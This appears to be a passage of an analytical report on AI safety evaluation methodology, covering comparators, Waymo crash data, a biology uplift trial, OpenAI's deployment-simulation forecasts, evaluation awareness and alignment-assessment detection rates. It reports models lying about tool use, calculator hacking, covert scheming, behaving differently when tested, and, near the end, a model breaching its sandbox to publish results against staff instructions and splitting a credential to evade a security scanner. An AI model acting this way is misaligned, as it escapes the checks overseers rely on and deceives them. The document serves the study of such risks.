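| Previous model | The developer keeps the old version in service | Whether the old version was safe enough to be a standard |
| Best available fixed model | A customer uses one other model for everything | How, and on which data, someone identified the best model |
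| Human performance | A person does the work | Which people, with how much time and which tools |
| People working without AI | People manage with other resources | Which resources they would really have |

A developer that compares each model only with the last one can let risk build up. If every release is 10% worse than the one before, and the developer treats 10% as "about the same", the failure rate after ten releases will be 2.6 times the original. Keeping one early model as a permanent second comparator would reveal the rise. The developer also has to rerun the old model on the current items with the current grader, because last year's published figure came from a different test. (The old model's rate can also serve as a simple forecast of the new one's, which is a separate use.)

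### The winner's curse

Comparing a system with the best single model requires deciding which model is best, and using the test results to decide gives that model an unfair advantage. Suppose 44 models all give harmful answers to 20% of requests, and testers try each one on its own random sample of 100 requests. Each measured rate will typically be off by about four points, and the lowest of the 44 will on average be about 12%. If the testers use that lowest rate as the standard, a system with a true rate of 20% will seem about eight points worse than the best model, although it is just as safe. On new requests, the winner's rate would return to about 20%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As with versions of one grader prompt, the effect is smaller when every model answers the same requests, as in most benchmarks.

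Larger tests reduce the advantage of picking a comparator after seeing the results, but not the part that comes from a change in the kinds of request. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about violence and 30% of requests about copyrighted text, while model B's rates are 20% and 5%. A company that has only seen requests about violence will choose A, and will get a harm rate of 30% on any requests about copyrighted text. Someone who picks the comparator after seeing the copyright results will choose B and report 5%. The 25-point gap would remain even with a million test requests.

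Bhatti and Vaddina measured both effects together, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety. They calculated how much lower the comparator's harm rate was when they chose the comparator on the test data instead of the training data. The difference was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits, depending on how many models they could choose from, and 4.5 to 11.3 points when they held out whole categories of request.

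In a separate run with held-out categories, they added the safety router from the opening section. The table gives average harm rates:

| Models to choose from | Best model on the test data | Best model on the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The two-model row shows the reversal described in the opening section, from 0.036 worse to 0.007 better. With 44 models, in each held-out part of the data at least one model gave no harmful answers, so even a perfect router could not have beaten the hindsight comparator.

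These results only weakly support buying a router. The median difference between the router and the model chosen on the training data was zero, because the router usually sent every request to that model. Under random splits, however, the router beat even the hindsight comparator on average.

The size of the hindsight advantage is also uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina's paper is a preprint, and only three of the seven safety datasets they examined met a criterion they had fixed in advance. With two models, removing the copyright requests from HELM Safety cut the extra advantage under held-out categories from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models, the full advantage was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two graders flagged it, but 1.2 points when one of those graders was used alone. On the routing benchmark whose method Bhatti and Vaddina question, choosing the comparator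 in hindsight made no difference when all 20 models were available. The direction of the bias is certain, however, because the comparator chosen in hindsight is the model with the lowest harm rate on the test data.

For a fair comparison, evaluators can choose the fixed model on the training data and freeze it before the test. They can report the model chosen in hindsight separately, as a limit that nobody could have reached in practice. The comparator should also be a model that people would be willing to use. In Bhatti and Vaddina's pool, the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

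### Which humans, under which conditions?

Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of laboratory problems, while ten biologists average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval for the average biologist runs from about 49% to 71%, so the model may be no better than average. The best of the ten will typically score about 83%. A developer could report that the model beats experts and a critic that it falls well short of the best one, and both would be using the same ten people. (The winner's curse applies to people too, since the top scorer was probably lucky as well as skilled.)

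Test conditions can matter as much as who takes the test. Biologists who have ten minutes per problem and a flat fee will do worse than the same biologists with a day, internet access and a bonus for correct answers. A poor human score makes a model look more alarming if the question is whether it has a dangerous skill, but better if the question is whether it is safe enough to replace people.

METR's time horizons use human working time as their unit, so they have the same problems. METR has measured human times for only a limited number of its long tasks, so the long end of its scale relies partly on estimates. Even measured times depend on who does the task. If a bug takes a newcomer six hours and the program's maintainer one hour, a model that fixes it has completed either a six-hour or a one-hour task, depending on whose time is used.

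*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took part in the human comparison, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and model tests. With these details, a reader could tell whether "expert performance" refers to virologists working for a day or graduate students working for ten minutes. A developer with no human comparison has to explain why and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.

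### Waymo and human drivers

The company Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities and has far more data on human comparison than most AI developers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
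|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures in the last row imply about three Waymo crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

The first dispute is over crashes that people never report. Companies must tell the federal government about even minor collisions, while many human drivers don't tell the police for fear of higher insurance premiums. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to compensate. It acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit the cities where its cars drive. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would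 be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates in the other two rows, so if people also fail to report some of those crashes, it has understated its advantage there.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute of US car insurers, filtered Waymo's crashes instead. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers kept only the crashes in company reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers.

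Deciding which crashes are comparable takes judgement. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on driverless cars from several companies, Jang (2026) tried five definitions of a comparable crash, which kept between 12% and 36% of 828 reports. But IIHS would have had to count about 200 driverless Waymo crashes, three times as many as it did, for the difference from human drivers to disappear.

The effect of location is harder to determine. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) and its smallest in Los Angeles (65%). Most of the variation comes from the human rates, which range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86. IIHS, counting all police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco but 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, it found that Waymo's crash rate was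 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may explain some of the disagreement about San Francisco. In an earlier edition of its data, Waymo says it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

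Driverless cars can be empty, which complicates comparisons of crash severity. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity and found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Of the 167 driverless cars, 87 had no passengers. Among those with passengers, the injury rate was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is approximate because cars with passengers may travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones. Airbag deployments should depend less on how many people are in a car, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for them as for injuries.

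Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A pedestrian benefits from a low crash rate per mile whether or not the car has passengers, but empty miles don't transport anyone. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crash rate would be 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate.

Some critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that they think this comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly test this argument. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human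 drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. These figures imply that the newest human-driven cars had about 20% fewer such claims than the average, so newer technology explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Waymo conducted the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent.

Waymo mainly compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to estimate their effect on current road safety. Someone deciding between a Waymo and a taxi might prefer a comparison with sober professional drivers. Waymo says no public data source gives crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers in enough detail.

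Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, where its reduction was only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. Comparing crashes by fault would therefore probably favour Waymo more, but someone would have to assign fault in thousands of human crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 serious Waymo crashes and concluded that the company could probably not have prevented most of them.

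Some experts remain unconvinced. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's record but quotes Henry Liu, who calls the numbers promising and says he has seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicle safety. IIHS has since published its study, which partly answers that complaint, but it too relies on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

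The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Changing the correction, the researchers or the age of the human-driven cars affects the size of the reduction, but Waymo's rate remains lower. The evidence is much weaker for deaths, freeways and snow, and it doesn't cover other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that those companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

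### People working without AI

Researchers who study whether AI helps people do something dangerous usually compare people who have access to it with a control group who don't. They call the difference in success uplift. A model's score on biology questions cannot measure uplift by itself, because the people it advises may misunderstand a correct answer, or might have found the same answer on the web without it.

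*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia and online textbooks, and could read forums without posting. The researchers blocked email, messaging and every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

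Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no evidence of uplift on its main measure, but the models could still have more than doubled the chance of success.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Results on smaller steps were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group (*P* = 0.059). A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

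The result depends on the control group's tools as well as on the models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and a control group without it might have done much worse, which would have made the models look more useful. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so their result doesn't measure how much AI would help someone who had to arrange all of that alone.

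A control group without AI becomes less realistic as search engines and other everyday software add language models. Suppose 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 12% with publicly available models, and 15% with a new model. The new model's uplift is nine percentage points over the internet alone and three over publicly available models. Someone who wants to know how much AI in general has added to the risk needs the first figure, while a company deciding whether to release the new model might reasonably use the second.

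Relying only on the smaller figure has the same drawback as comparing each model only with its predecessor. If five companies in turn each add three percentage points to the success rate, each can describe its own contribution as small, even though the rate rises from 12% to 27%. A trial with three groups could measure both kinds of uplift, but it would need many more people. If the true rates were 15% and 12%, a conventional test would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

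Researchers could save a lot of money by comparing every new model with the old control group's 6% success rate. But later volunteers may have more experience with laboratory work or AI, and the staff may run the trial differently, so these differences could explain some of the change in results. If researchers recruit a new control group instead, they have to stop its members from using AI. In the 2025 trial, only four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. If 30% of a later control group secretly used the new model in this example, the group's success rate would rise from 6% to 8.7%, and the measured uplift would fall from nine points to 6.3.

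The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

### Reporting several comparisons

A developer should decide before the test which decision the result is meant to inform, and name the comparator that fits it. If other comparators are also defensible, it can report them all. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot tested the new version, the old version and the rival on the same 1,000 conversations. It also reviewed 500 calls to nurses and followed 300 people who looked up their symptoms without AI. It could publish this table:

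| The new chatbot compared with | Difference in dangerous outcomes (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its previous version | −2.0 | −3.2 to −0.8 |
| The best rival, chosen on earlier data | +1.0 | +0.1 to +1.9 |
| Nurses | +2.0 | +0.6 to +3.4 |
| People without AI | −5.0 | −8.2 to −1.8 |

The first two intervals are narrow partly because the chatbots answered the same questions. In the first row, both versions failed in 20 conversations, only the new one failed in 10, and only the old one failed in 30. The standard error of the difference is √(40 − 20²/1,000)/1,000, or 0.63 points. It would be 0.88 points if the versions had been tested on separate samples.

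The last two rows also depend on who was in each group. Callers to a nurse may be sicker than chatbot users, which would make the nurses' cases harder. The developer could compare similar cases or assign people at random to a nurse or the chatbot. Until it does, it should report those two results as differences in outcomes between groups, which the chatbot may not have caused.

Since the sign changes from row to row, the headline "safer" would mislead on its own. An accurate headline would be "safer than our previous version, but less safe than the best rival." The developer should also publish how often each chatbot refused harmless questions, because a chatbot that refused everything would give no dangerous answers.

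The chatbot's own result, 30 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, belongs beside the table, along with the version and test date of every comparator. If the rival releases a new model, readers can replace the second row without repeating the rest of the test, as long as the developer has kept the conversations and the grader.

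## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

A developer that calls its new model "safer than the previous version" before release is implicitly predicting that users will receive fewer harmful answers after the release than before it. Anyone who has the conversations from after the release can check this prediction, but developers have rarely published such checks. The most detailed is OpenAI's June 2026 study of GPT-5.4 and three earlier releases, which used a method called deployment simulation.

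### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues start from conversations that people had with the previous model:

1. They draw a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT, remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the team adds any it finds to the list.
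4. The team freezes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measures its rate in the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

For example, someone may have asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip and then asked what the train would cost. The simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that question, and GPT-5.4 writes the reply. Testers don't have to guess what users will ask, and common requests appear as often in the test as they did in real use. The method covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

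The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, from hateful content to false claims about work the model had done. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data. The study excluded business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

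### How accurate the forecasts were

This table gives six of the 20 categories, including the best and worst cases, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
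| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted a large fall in the browser trick that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Based on the published figures, the median error across all 20 categories was a factor of about 1.5, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of two.

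Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some categories are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue gave 0.87.

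The data did not support the team's registered hypothesis that its forecasts would beat that simple assumption. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average log loss was slightly worse (*P* = 0.66). A few common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation would have come out ahead without the false facts category, so the result depends too much on one category to show that the method adds nothing.

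The simulation did better where rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of those 11 categories. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and using the old rate as the forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected because their rates changed. A developer can only select categories where the forecast differs from the old rate. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. It got the direction right in five of them and was closer than the old rate in four.

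OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories have such tests, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model. The rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. It is fair to count these as misses, since a test that always gives zero can't predict an increase, but they account for much of the gap between the two methods. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Without the three ties, the figures were 17 and 16 out of 24.

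The study's revisions also affect how far its results can be trusted. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation.

| Forecasts | More accurate than old rates | *P* | More accurate than difficult prompts | *P* |
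|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts are a fair test of the method, because nobody could have tuned them to the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final comparison with difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory. The difficult prompts were also a weak alternative, because the team converted scores on them into expected rates by fitting a line to just three earlier models in each category. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

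### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. Call the resulting rate the rerun rate. Then:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / actual rate)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares the simulation with the real product on the same kind of traffic. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the product. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The two ratios can offset each other, so an accurate forecast may contain two large errors.

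This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users ask. OpenAI suspects the main fault was a difference in the software used to generate replies, and says it has since fixed that difference. Forecasts for a later release would have to confirm this. The effect of traffic may not stay small, since people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that no old conversation contains.

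In a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this. Forecasts based on the most recent weeks may therefore do better than those based on several months.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tool calls depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had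 none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

Researchers outside OpenAI can try the method on WildChat, the public collection of older conversations. Over three releases, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat is therefore good enough for a rough warning about ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it works as well for other companies' models, whose users may ask for different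 things.

### What a matching forecast can hide

The forecasts and the measured outcomes relied on the same graders, and when misbehaviour is this rare, even very rare grader errors can distort the comparison. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 30 harmless replies in every 100,000. If the true rate of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies is 5 in the simulation and 15 in real use, the measured rates are 35 and 45. The forecast then seems to be off by a factor of about 1.3, when the true factor is 3. People could check for wrongly flagged replies with fairly little work by reviewing a random sample of flagged replies from both sources, but finding missed cases would take far more labels.

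The shared blind spot described in the opening section could also grow, because some graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and a later model may stop writing down its intentions.

The study also claims that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time. The claim assumes that the audit detects every new kind that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is one retrospective success, in which the audit found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

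Only OpenAI can repeat the main analysis, because only OpenAI has the conversations. In November 2026, it gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI lists models, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems among the resources, but does not mention users' conversations, which an outsider would need to recalculate the production rates.

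### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make testing itself a cause of distribution shift. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
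| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden checks will catch a false answer is metagaming, even if it reaches no conclusion on whether it is being tested.

The first row measures whether GPT-5.2 *can* recognise a test when asked. It recognised 99.9% of competition mathematics problems as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style wording, but it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while solving them. The 26.8% in the second row comes mainly from one large set of scenarios, where the rate was 44%. The rate was 4% or less in 13 of the 15 sets in that group.

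The simulation also had an advantage in this comparison, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model might notice that it did not write the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring on this point, because the model's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 times in real use.

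A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares stated awareness in tests and in real traffic, warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Researchers can look for unstated awareness in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found signs of unstated awareness on about 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of each to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Such a classifier may only be detecting a difference in topic or format, as Fomin's did when it identified the dataset a prompt came from.

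Measures of evaluation awareness may not agree with each other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, in which only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. How often a model detects tests is therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes.

Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

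### Awareness can make a model look better or worse

People often worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training o3 on rules against scheming cut its covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions increased when researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of the others. The tasks where it mentioned a test may have differed in other ways, so awareness may not have caused the gap.

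In a study that OpenAI cited in December 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings while working on code, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

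A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified this as the aim, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting hostile instructions planted in the material. In the second case, they presumably treated the warning as one of the planted instructions and ignored it. The real cases matched the test only approximately, so some of the gap between test and real results may come from differences between the tasks.

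OpenAI says that models with better scores on this test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was informative for comparing models. The support for this is limited because there were only six models, and with that few, a rank correlation below about 0.89 would not be significant at the 5% level. The gap between test and real-use results also varied by up to 27 points between models, which is enough to reverse a ranking. For example, if two models scored 50% and 40% in the test and did 10 and 37 points better in real use, they would end up at 60% and 77%. A large difference in test scores is therefore better evidence of a real difference than a small one.

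Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in deployment-like conditions. They prove that testers can't work it out from an average score. Suppose half of a benchmark's items look like tests and half look like real use. One model misbehaves on every test-like item and never on the others, while a second misbehaves half the time on both. Both score 50%, however many items the benchmark contains. To show the difference, testers have to report results for the two kinds of item separately.

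How much the differential matters depends on the claim. If a model sabotages a task in a test, the test shows that it can do so, whatever the differential. A claim about how often it does so in real use needs an estimate of the differential, and a claim that the rate is below some limit can turn out to be false. In one of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If awareness of being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. For the six models that Hsu and Arnesen tested, the error was in the safe direction, because the test understated how often the models respected warnings.

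### Models that wait for a real opportunity

A more fundamental objection is that tests have to be safe. Testers can't give an untrusted model a real chance to cause a disaster, but a useful deployment may. A capable model with harmful aims could behave well until it recognised such a chance. Safety researchers call this difference between tests and deployment the safe-to-dangerous shift.

Such a model would defeat the kind of validation OpenAI carried out. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations offer few chances to do serious damage, so the model would behave well both in the simulation and after release, and the forecasts would be accurate. It would not need to recognise most tests, because it could wait to misbehave until it saw something no test could contain, such as months of consistent evidence that real people were relying on its work. Reweighting the results wouldn't help, because the old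 data contain no such cases.

There are several replies, each with a weakness:

- Today's models have limited abilities, so testers may be able to put an upper limit on how well a model recognises real opportunities. But measuring this is itself a test, and a model with harmful aims could do badly on purpose.
- Testers could build one set of cases that imitates tests and another that imitates deployment, and make them easier to tell apart than the real ones. If the model fails to separate them, it would probably fail in reality too. This requires knowing every cue that separates the real ones, and a single overlooked cue, such as the date, could be enough.
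- Tools that read a model's internal activity might reveal a plan that its behaviour conceals. To validate them, researchers would need examples from dangerous deployments, which they can't safely collect.
- Training may produce crude habits instead of a patient strategy, and crude habits would show up in tests. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study often misjudged what the test was about, which fits this reply, although later models may make fewer such mistakes.

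The objection is strongest for rare, deliberate and catastrophic acts. A good record of forecasting everyday misbehaviour is almost no evidence that a model won't commit them. The objection is much weaker for faults like calculator hacking, which occur in ordinary conversations and don't depend on the model waiting for an opportunity.

### The unknown detection rate of alignment assessments

In an alignment assessment, evaluators search for signs that a model has harmful aims, for example by reading transcripts, tempting it to misbehave and examining its internal activity. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that they would have found a serious problem if there were one. Suppose the chance of a serious problem was 10% beforehand, and the assessment never raises a false alarm:

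| Detection rate | Chance of a serious problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

If an assessment detects 20% of serious hidden faults, a clean result barely lowers the probability that a model has one. The true detection rate is unknown because nobody has a collection of models with confirmed serious hidden faults that developed naturally.

Researchers can build a substitute reference standard by training models, called model organisms, to have known faults. They then test whether assessors who don't know about the faults can find them. If assessors find eight out of ten, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. Including models without planted faults would also show how often assessors raise false alarms.

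Applying that 80% to a new model requires the transport assumption that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which there is good reason to doubt. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* points out that researchers build model organisms because they can't find natural examples by observing behaviour. The faults they plant do show in behaviour, which makes these models easier to catch than the ones people are worried about. A method meant to read a model's internal activity may succeed on them just by picking up the visible misbehaviour. A high detection rate on planted faults therefore probably overstates how well assessors would find natural ones, while a low rate is more informative because assessors who miss the easy cases are unlikely to catch the hard ones.

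### Failures that appear over many steps

Many tests send a single prompt and check whether the model refuses. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that such tests can miss how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard. In one example, a user plans a romance scam while claiming to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the aim. A model that refuses every question about suicide also scores well on refusal rate, even though a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

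Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Scores then depend heavily on the length of the conversation. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail 5% of one-turn tests and about 40% of ten-turn tests. Testers should choose lengths that match real use and publish them. They should also check the simulated user against real conversations, because it may give up sooner than a determined person would.

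Length made an even greater difference for an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, although the task's instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

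In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never checked the whole credential. A test that evaluated each action separately could have passed every step.

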